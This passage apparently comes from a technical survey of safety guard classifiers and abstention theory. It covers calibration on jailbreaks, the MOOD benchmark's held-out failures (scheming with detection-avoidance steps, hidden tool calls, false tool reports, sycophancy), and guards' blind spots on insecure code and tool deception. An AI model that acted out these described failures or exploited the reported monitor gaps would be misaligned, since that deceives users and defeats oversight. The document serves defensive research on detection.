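The researchers also tested the guards on jailbreaks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Here are the calibration errors for prompts, next to those for plainly worded requests from the same collection (though not the same requests):

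| Guard | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

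Calibration got much worse for the three guards that had been best on plain requests. The other three were already badly calibrated and changed less. Prompt length did not explain the errors well, since the first Llama Guard's error was between 66% and 77% for short, medium and long jailbreaks.

The guards were better calibrated when they judged chatbots' replies to these jailbreaks, with errors between 12% and 31%. But calibration varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply. The first Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, although each group had fewer than 70 replies.

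Contextual calibration, the correction shown in the last column of the table, needs no labelled data. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gives that label on an input without content, such as a space, and rescales the results to add up to 1. On such an input, the first Llama Guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.755 and "unsafe" 0.245. If it gives a prompt a 0.60 probability of being safe, dividing 0.60 by 0.755 and 0.40 by 0.245, then rescaling, lowers the probability of "safe" to 0.33, so the label changes to "unsafe".

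With two labels, temperature scaling and contextual calibration both leave the order of a guard model's harm estimates unchanged, so neither can help it catch more attacks at a given false positive rate. Contextual calibration only adds a constant to the difference between the logits.

These figures are for guards from 2023 and 2024. Newer guards may be better calibrated, as the one from Lek and colleagues appears to be, but calibration errors measured on different test sets are hard to compare.

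### Keeping known failures out of training

Developers train published guards on huge collections of safety data, so an outside researcher can't easily tell which failures are new to a guard. Even a new failure would soon enter the training data of the next version. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems in their May 2026 benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by training their own guards on restricted data and testing them on kinds of failure they had left out.

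For the training data, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. A language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful the results were. The seven kinds of failure kept for testing were:

- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with a harmful request in a disguised form.
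- **False reports about tools:** the assistant pretends that a failed call succeeded or that a missing tool exists.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly takes an unrequested action, such as sending the user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a hidden harmful plan and steps to avoid detection.
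- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user and endorses false beliefs.
- **Controlling replies:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

The prompts in the first four sets are unlike the training prompts. The last three sets use prompts from the same source as the training data. Only their replies are new, so a detector cannot recognise failures on these sets by topic.

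A language model checked samples of the guard's training conversations for each kind of failure. It flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of them for six kinds and 7.8% for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these flags to mistakes by the checking model. The underlying language models had probably read about many of these failures during pretraining, so the failures are new only to the guard's safety training.

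Every method had to use a threshold that flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the familiar source, or about 22 of them. To combine a guard with a novelty score, the researchers added the two:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations, so the unfamiliar failures played no part in the choice. This table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

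| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
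| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The ensemble of five guards, scored by its most alarmed member, averaged 37.1% over all eight sets.

The benefit of the novelty scores depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. In a separate comparison, adding both scores raised average recall across the eight sets by about 2 percentage points at a 0.5% false positive rate and by 6 points at 2%. The guard alone reached 44.1% average recall at a 2% false positive rate, nearly matching the combined system at 1%. A developer could therefore get almost the same recall without the novelty scores by accepting twice as many false alarms on familiar conversations.

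### Why each signal helped where it did

Perplexity averages over every token in a conversation, so it works best when much of the text is unusual. Suppose a conversation has 200 familiar tokens, each with a $-\ln p$ of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If a flattering reply raises 100 of them to 4, the average becomes 3 and the perplexity 20. If a false report raises only 10 of them to 8, the average becomes 2.3 and the perplexity 10. When Feng and colleagues examined individual conversations, they found many surprising tokens in flattery but few in a lie about a tool.

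Mahalanobis distance depends on the guard's internal features, so even a short passage can raise it if the guard represents that passage differently from familiar text. Feng and colleagues plotted these features for a guard built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Most familiar conversations lay along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near that line, and adding the distance improved recall on them relatively little. The two kinds of tool deception and the insecure code lay further away and had the largest relative gains in recall.

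Those relative gains are misleading because the guard alone caught almost none of these failures. On insecure code, the larger guard's recall rose from 0% to only 3.2%. One likely reason is that the guard's score is added to the novelty score, so a confident prediction that a program is safe can outweigh a fairly high novelty score. On these three sets, the smaller guard's distance score worked better alone than averaged with perplexity. Averaging them cut recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

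Last-token features from the trained guard also worked better than those from the original language model, with eight-set averages of 44.8% and 39.4%. Earlier research had suggested using the original model's features, because it found that training for one task can make novel text harder to detect. The guard makes its decision from the last token, so training may concentrate safety-related information there.

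### Larger guards and more varied data

Feng and colleagues also compared guards of different sizes. These are averages over all eight sets:

| Language model | Guard alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

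The smallest Qwen guard with both scores slightly outperformed the largest one without them, even though the largest has about 20 times as many parameters. This supports adding novelty detection to a small guard. The Gemma results are less encouraging, since the scores added only 0.4 points for the largest model. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings are the cause, because they used the same settings for all model sizes.

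More varied training data might make novelty detection less necessary. To test this, the researchers added six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure to the training data and tested the guard on the seventh. An improvement could come simply from one of the six being similar to the seventh. They therefore also trained six guards, each with just one of the added kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

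| Failure left out | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

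Feng and colleagues conclude that variety itself clearly helped only on some kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool calls, and that developers should not rely on it alone. But their comparison favours the six guards, because each may flag a different 1% of safe conversations. Together they may flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags 1%.

The last column also averages 51.8%, well above the 39.2% that the original guard reached with both novelty scores. When labelled examples of several other failures were available, adding them to the training data therefore helped more than adding the scores. Neither approach caught more than a few percent of the insecure code.

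### Harmless novelty

The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations from the familiar source, machine-translated into Swahili. At the threshold that flagged 1% of the English ones, the guard alone flagged none of the Swahili ones. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

At that threshold, the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. It usually gave a harmless joke in Swahili a far higher novelty score than a program with a security hole. A novelty score can therefore be almost unrelated to the importance of what is new.

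The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall across the eight sets stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can be enough because extreme values strongly affect a variance. Suppose 40,000 familiar conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction in feature space, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations out. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about $1+20\times100^2/40{,}000=6$. A Swahili conversation's squared deviation, divided by the variance, then falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

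The repair also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so only the guard is left to detect them. The benchmark contains none, so it doesn't test whether the guard can. The guard raised no false alarms, but that doesn't show it can tell harmful Swahili conversations from safe ones, since a guard that labeled every Swahili conversation safe would also raise none.

Developers can repeat this repair for each new kind of harmless input they find, but someone must first confirm that the flagged inputs are harmless. The first users of a new language or file format would still face the false alarms.

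### Updating the guard after each detection

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard from a small guard classifier, based on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and a Mahalanobis detector. When the detector flags a prompt, the system trains the guard on it by adjusting small add-on matrices while keeping the original weights fixed.

The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks in ten formats. Of the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5% on the 954 familiar prompts. The guard reached its best recall on a new format after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. When one guard learned all ten formats in sequence, it caught every held-out jailbreak, and its performance on familiar prompts hardly changed.

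Detection was easier in this test than it would be in use. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 jailbreaks, a form of outlier exposure, which gave it examples of the kind of novel input it had to detect. They also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are much longer, so the classifier may have separated some of them by length alone.

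The updates used only prompts that the detector had correctly identified as jailbreaks. In deployment, the detector would also flag novel prompts that are harmless. If the system automatically labelled these as unsafe, a few questions in Swahili could train the guard to block the language. The tests, as described, include no harmless prompts in the ten formats, so a guard could score perfectly by learning to classify every encoded message as dangerous.

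### Modelling typical use

The method of Ganguly and colleagues, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs no harmful examples. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and converted them into features with three text encoders. Around each safe prompt they drew a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and around each new prompt a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Four statistics describe how the balls overlap:

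- whether the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball
- how many safe prompts' balls contain it
- what share of the safe prompts lie inside its own ball
- whether its own ball contains any safe prompt at all

A simple model of these statistics, fitted to safe data, then gives the novelty score.

The developers' conference poster reports an AUROC between 0.963 and 0.994 for one version of the method on six collections of toxic and hateful text. Results on other data varied much more. The AUROC was 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but 0.810 on HarmBench and 0.580 on XSTest, which deliberately includes safe prompts worded like dangerous ones. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, the method had to flag 58.5% of the safe ones.

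In most of these tests, the safe examples came from the method's own collections of instructions and the harmful ones from elsewhere. Several of the hate-speech collections consist of social-media posts, which a detector could recognise by style regardless of whether they were hateful. The multilingual test has a similar problem. The detector had to separate harmful prompts in up to 14 languages from safe prompts in the original collection, so flagging everything in Japanese would have counted as a success. Language can't fully explain the results, because harmful English prompts scored just as high, but the test doesn't show how the method treats a harmless question in Japanese.

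The safe and harmful examples in HH-RLHF came from the same source, with replies that people had preferred counted as safe and those they had rejected counted as harmful. On this dataset, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred replies also contain a lot of toxic text, which made the test unusually hard. As a counterexample, they report an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as students' questions.

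In deployment, the method may miss an isolated attack, because two of the statistics depend on the other new prompts. In a batch full of similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. A single attack among ordinary messages has only distant neighbours, so its ball is larger and may contain many safe prompts, which the method treats as a sign of familiarity.

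### Signals from the protected model

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, try to detect jailbreaks by measuring uncertainty in the chatbot's reply. They expect a chatbot with safety training to assign high probabilities to its tokens when it answers a harmless question or refuses a plainly harmful one, and lower probabilities when a successful jailbreak makes it produce text that its training discouraged. Their score is a weighted average of $-\ln p$ over the first ten tokens of the reply, where $p$ is a token's probability and tokens that contribute more to the meaning get more weight.

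For Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. The detector caught all successful jailbreaks, and 72% of the replies it flagged were responses to them. It failed on Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, where jailbreaks scored no higher than harmless prompts and it caught 33% of the successful ones. The main experiment used 50 prompts of each type and, for most models, one combination of disguises, so it provides little evidence about other formats.

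Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless prompts, so the detector flags about 25% of them by design. If 10 of 10,000 conversations were successful jailbreaks and the detector caught all 10, it would also flag about 2,500 harmless conversations.

*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) analyses the prompt together with the reply. A disguised prompt may look harmless on its own, but the reply can reveal what it requested. Analysing both raised the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.871 to as much as 0.934 on three benchmarks. Guards are also better calibrated on replies to jailbreaks, which suggests that replies are easier to judge than prompts. But the guards in *MOOD* read both sides of the conversation and still missed more than half of the jailbreaks, so access to replies isn't sufficient.

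A developer can also prompt a language model to state how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable. Feng and colleagues tried this with models trained to follow general instructions. On its own, Gemma 2 9B's stated uncertainty had an average recall of only 10.3% across the eight sets. Adding it to the guard's score raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2% while flagging only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. This gain was less than half that from Mahalanobis distance, but it came with almost none of the false alarms.

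The results varied widely between models. Stated uncertainty alone caught 25.0% with the largest Qwen model and nothing with three of the other five, possibly because models repeat a few round numbers. If 2% of safe conversations receive the most uncertain answer, no threshold can flag exactly 1% of them, and a threshold that must flag no more than 1% flags nothing.

The same instruction-following models also rated conversations against a written set of rules. Gemma 2 9B's ratings caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method in the main comparison, but were far worse than the guard overall. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports better results from a strong general model judging agents' actions. On a held-out set of realistic actions, the judge was about 84% to 85% accurate and blocked almost no safe actions, while hand-written rules were 48% accurate. Such a judge may have learned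 from much more information about possible harms than a guard with restricted training, but its developers can't easily tell which test cases were new to it.

### Whether a test measures novelty, topic or harm

The results range from near-perfect detection to almost none partly because the tests reward different things:

| Study | Inputs that should pass | Inputs to catch | False positive rate | What could separate the two groups |
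|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | safe conversations from the training source | seven kinds of failure left out of training | 1% | harm, or a new form or topic in four of the seven |
| Yang and colleagues | plain prompts, both safe and harmful | jailbreaks in ten formats | about 3.5% | format or length |
| Ganguly and colleagues, main tests | safe instructions | harmful text from other collections | whatever gives 95% recall | harm, topic, style or language |
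| Rubenbauer and colleagues | harmless and plainly harmful prompts | successful jailbreaks | about 25% | the chatbot's uncertainty about its reply |

Two thirds of the prompts that AdaptiveGuard's detector was supposed to pass as familiar were harmful. Its score of 95.5% therefore measures how well it recognises formats, and the classifier still has to judge harm. MOOD counts a detection as a success only if the conversation is harmful, allows few false alarms, and includes failures that differ from good behaviour in a single detail. On its jailbreak set, which is the closest to the other tests, the novelty scores raised recall from 46.3% to 70.0%.

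To separate novelty from harm, a developer could test harmless and harmful requests, each in a familiar and a new format. For example, the test could include a recipe question and a request for stolen card numbers, each in plain text and encoded. A detector that reacts only to the format would flag both encoded messages, while one that reacts only to the topic would give each request the same score in either form. A useful harm predictor would flag the request for card numbers and pass the recipe question in either form, but it would need to abstain on any message it could not decode.

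## What abstention can guarantee and what it costs

A guard that abstains on a message it cannot decode avoids a possible error, but abstaining can take up a reviewer's time or delay a task. A developer who knows the size of these drawbacks and the true probability of harm can calculate when the guard should abstain.

### Chow's rule

Chi-Keung Chow proposed the standard rule in 1970. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system finds the decision with the lowest expected loss and abstains if even that loss exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let $M$ and $F$ again be the losses from a miss and a false alarm, so that passing an action with harm probability $p$ has expected loss $pM$ and blocking it $(1-p)F$. If abstaining costs $c$, the rule is

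$$\text{pass if } p<\frac cM,\qquad \text{block if } p>1-\frac cF,\qquad \text{otherwise abstain}$$

With $M=4$, $F=1$ and $c=0.5$, the system passes actions whose predicted probability of harm is below 0.125, blocks those above 0.5 and abstains in between. The better of passing and blocking never has an expected loss above 0.8, so abstaining doesn't reduce expected loss if $c$ is 0.8 or more.

Here is the rule applied to the 20 familiar actions from the earlier example, for which the predictor is perfectly calibrated:

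| Harm estimate | Number | Harmful | Decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | pass | 4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | abstain | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | block | 1 |

The total is 7.5, compared with 8 if the system had to block the middle group. If each abstention added only 0.1 to the total, the system would abstain on all 20 actions, and the total would be 2.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system makes a decision, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. Abstaining on the middle group lowers coverage from 100% to 75% and selective risk from 0.40 to 0.33. A developer who can't assign a loss to abstention can instead fix one of these two quantities and optimise the other. Franc and colleagues prove that in each case the best strategy is to rank inputs by the expected loss of the best decision and abstain on those above a threshold.

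When losses are unequal, ranking by confidence can give a different order from ranking by expected loss. The predictor is more confident about the first group (90%) than the last (80%), but the expected loss per action is also higher in the first group (0.4) than in the last (0.2). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below each threshold, not its exact value.

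The rule fails when the harm estimate is on the wrong side of the decision threshold, as it is for the five cloud-tool actions with an estimate of 0.1 and a true harm rate of 0.6. The system allows all five, which raises selective risk from 0.33 to 0.85.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way to limit errors on new inputs without trusting such estimates. In their model, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled inputs from a familiar distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution $Q$, which can be anything. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to abstain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, these must satisfy

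$$\text{rej}_P+\text{err}_Q\le\epsilon$$

where $\text{rej}_P$ is the share of familiar inputs on which the system abstains and $\text{err}_Q$ is the share of test inputs that it accepts and mislabels.

The definition doesn't limit how often the system abstains on test inputs, because the training data might not cover any of them. But the share of test inputs on which it abstains is at most $\text{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. If a new kind of fraud replaces 5% of familiar traffic, the abstention rate rises by at most 5 percentage points.

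The impossibility of general OOD detection doesn't rule this out, because the learner is given unlabelled inputs from the new source and doesn't have to identify which of them are novel. It only has to abstain where the training labels don't determine the answer.

### Rejectron on ten deletion jobs

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, first fits an ordinary classifier. It then looks for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and abstains on the inputs where they disagree.

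Suppose a deletion job is harmful if the number of files it affects reaches an unknown threshold. In the training data, jobs with 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 files were safe, and jobs with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 were harmful. The ten unlabelled test jobs have 10, 50, 90, 300, 600, 650, 700, 800, 900 and 1,500 files. The fitted classifier $h$ happens to flag jobs with 500 or more files.

Each candidate rule's score is the share of accepted test jobs on which it disagrees with $h$, minus 11 times the share of training jobs on which it disagrees with $h$. The multiplier is one more than the number of training jobs.

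| Candidate flags jobs from | Disagreement on test jobs | Disagreement on training jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 files | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 files | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 files | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Let the tolerance $\epsilon$ be 0.15. In the first round, Rejectron picks the candidate that starts at 1,000 files, so the system will abstain on jobs with 500 to 999 files. In the second round, the best remaining candidates disagree with $h$ only about the 300-file job. Their score of 0.1 is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops and the system accepts that job as safe.

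The 300-file job may be a mistake, but there cannot be many such mistakes. The true rule fits the training data, so it is always among the candidates. If $h$ mislabelled more than 15% of the test jobs and the system accepted them, the true rule would score above 0.15 and the algorithm would continue.

Rejectron also never abstains on a training job, because a single disagreement there outweighs disagreements on any number of test jobs. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test jobs, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. This limit on rounds keeps the abstention region simple enough that standard learning theory also bounds how often Rejectron abstains on new jobs of a familiar kind.

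The system predicts harm for a job with a million files instead of abstaining, because every threshold rule that fits the training data classifies the job as harmful. A distance-based score would flag the job as novel because it is far from all the training data.

Rejectron could also help with the lie about the failed tool call. If the test data contain many such conversations, the rule "truthful reports of tool calls are safe" fits the training labels but gives different predictions from "tool calls are safe" on the test data. Rejectron searches for rules that differ in this way, whereas an ensemble includes one only if a random seed happens to produce it.

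### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

With threshold rules, the developer could simply abstain between 100 and 1,000 files without seeing any test jobs. Slightly richer rules make this impossible.

Suppose jobs are harmful only during one short, unknown period of the day, such as when a backup runs. The training data contain 1,000 jobs at different times, all safe. These times divide the day into 1,001 gaps, and the backup could be in any of them. Nearly every new job also falls in a gap, so a system that abstains on all jobs in gaps is useless. If it accepts them all, an attacker who knows when the backup runs can send every job then.

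With 1,000 unlabelled test jobs, the system can label everything safe except in gaps that contain more than 32 test jobs, where it abstains. The backup fits within one gap, so the system mislabels at most 32 test jobs, or 3.2%. At most 30 gaps can exceed the limit, and together they contain about 3% of familiar jobs, or somewhat more if the attacker picks the widest gaps. A limit of 10 jobs per gap would reduce errors to 1% but allow 90 gaps to exceed it. Mislabelling and abstention on familiar jobs balance at a limit near $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$.

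Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for any class of rules with finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and intervals have 2. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled inputs, the abstention rate on familiar inputs and the error rate on test inputs are both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For some classes no algorithm can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. When training and test data match, the error falls faster, roughly as $d/n$. For $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, their bound guarantees with 95% certainty that the algorithm abstains on at most 3.4% of familiar inputs and makes errors on at most 6.8% of test inputs.

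They also tested the attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each to the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without using the test data, had an error rate of 77% on this set, compared with 0.8% when the unfamiliar images were capital letters. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, had few errors and few false rejections on both test sets.

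Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a fixed price $c$ on each abstention, as Chow did, with an error costing 1. Their method chooses abstentions to minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the training labels, a caution similar to that of the Bayesian guardrail. Its expected loss is at most

$$c\cdot\text{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

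With $d=10$ and a million inputs, the second term is 0.0004. The method avoids the square root because it optimises the loss on the test data and doesn't separately limit abstentions on familiar inputs.

Both methods need a batch of test inputs, so they suit a daily check better than a guard that must respond immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest such a check for images, which people could inspect and block afterward.

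### Deciding one input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which the learner must decide on each input as it arrives. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner receives either a clean input from a fixed distribution or one injected by an adversary, without knowing which. It predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. Similarly, a doctor should decline to diagnose symptoms outside their expertise but not routine ones.

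If a learner cannot abstain, an adversary can force it to make endless mistakes, even on threshold rules. The adversary keeps choosing inputs in the range where the threshold might still lie, so either label the learner predicts could be wrong. The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force this way, and it is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settled how well a learner can do with abstention. Suppose first that it knows the clean distribution. For threshold rules, let $g$ be the probability that a clean input falls in the undecided range. The learner tracks the quantity $1+\beta g$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. An input in the range splits it into two parts with probabilities $g_0$ and $g_1$, only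 one of which will remain undecided once the label is known. The learner abstains if both $1+\beta g_0$ and $1+\beta g_1$ exceed three quarters of the current value. Since $g_0+g_1$ is at most $g$, this requires

$$2+\beta g>\tfrac32(1+\beta g)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g<\frac1\beta$$

The learner therefore abstains only when a clean input is very unlikely to land in the undecided range. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the larger value. If the prediction is wrong, the smaller value remains, and this is at most three quarters of the previous value. The value starts at no more than $1+\beta$ and never falls below 1, so the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes.

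For richer classes, the learner also uses the probability that the remaining rules can label $k$ random clean inputs in every possible way, for each $k$ up to the VC dimension $d$. The bounds are

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}\qquad \mathbb E[\text{clean abstentions}]\le\frac{2T}{\beta}$$

With $d=10$ and $\beta=T=1{,}000{,}000$, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions on clean inputs. Increasing $\beta$ to a billion raises the mistake bound to 720 and cuts the expected abstentions on clean inputs to 0.002. The mistake bound holds in every run, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects or how it adapts to the learner.

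Knowing the clean distribution is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the 2023 algorithm needs exact answers to questions about the distribution. The number of clean samples needed to estimate those answers naively would grow as $T$ to a power proportional to $d$.

When the learner doesn't know the distribution, the cost is much higher. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first useful guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off: for any $a$ from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order $T^a$ and clean abstentions to order $d\,T^{1-a}$. For some classes, no learner can improve on both. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

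| $a$ | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 316,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 316 |

The reason is that clean and injected inputs can look alike. Edelman and Goel divide the $T$ rounds into about $\sqrt T$ blocks, so a million rounds make 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block uses about 1,000 new kinds of input, only one of which is harmful. The inputs in one random block are clean, and the adversary injects all the others. An abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on a clean input and counting against the learner. Predicting "safe" on a new kind of input has a similar chance of being wrong, and what the learner finds in one block doesn't help in the next. The expected total of errors and counted abstentions is therefore of order 1,000 whatever the learner does. The harmful kinds lie along one path through a tree, which keeps the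 VC dimension at 1.

The guarantee for an unknown distribution assumes that the adversary plans all injections in advance. If the adversary adapts, the bound for linear classifiers with $p$ features has an extra term of order $p^5(\ln T)^5$. With ten features and a million rounds, $p^5(\ln T)^5$ is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the constant factor is tiny.

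The learner must also see the correct label after each prediction, although Blanchard and colleagues show that hiding labels after abstentions makes little difference. If an action predictor blocks an action as harmful, nobody finds out what the action would have done, so the learner doesn't get that label.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

A bound of 480 mistakes is not enough if one of them can be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore measure the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds. This is the product of each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has occurred earlier. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows the right action for the current input. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds minus its own.

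The first result is a proof that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help in only a vanishing share of rounds can have a regret close to 1. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the others and takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. The mentor always acts safely, so the agent's regret is close to 1.

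Asking for help is enough under two further conditions. The first is local generalisation, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if no small region of inputs is too likely. The agent mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and asks for help when the proposed action has no precedent close enough to the current input. Plaut and colleagues note that a general OOD detector could supply this distance.

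Both the regret and the share of rounds with questions approach zero as $T$ grows, but very slowly when inputs have many features. With $n$ features, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with one feature give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, while ten features give a regret of 0.52 and 720,000 questions. An agent whose inputs are screens of text would ask in almost every round, unless somebody found a representation with very few features in which similar inputs require the same action.

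### Knowing when to stop

An agent's early actions also affect which situations it meets later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that imitates an expert in an environment that has changed. The agent learns from complete records of the expert in the old environment, but from the new one it has only the situations the expert went through, without the expert's actions. It must rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it must perform almost as well as the expert until it stops.

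The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the old records and a small group of other policies, called "validators", that fit them too. The agent follows the first policy and stops when any validator would act differently. In the branch clean-up, suppose the old records contain only local branches. "Delete all matching branches" and "delete matching local branches" both fit those records. The two policies differ at the first matching branch on the shared server, so the agent stops before deleting it.

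A few validators can cover a huge number of possible policies. Suppose we draw 19 validators and the expert's policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy departs from the agent's before any validator does is at most 1 in 20. The expert's policy isn't random, but a result from game theory shows that some way of drawing the validators achieves the same bound, on average over the observed routes, for every policy that fits the records.

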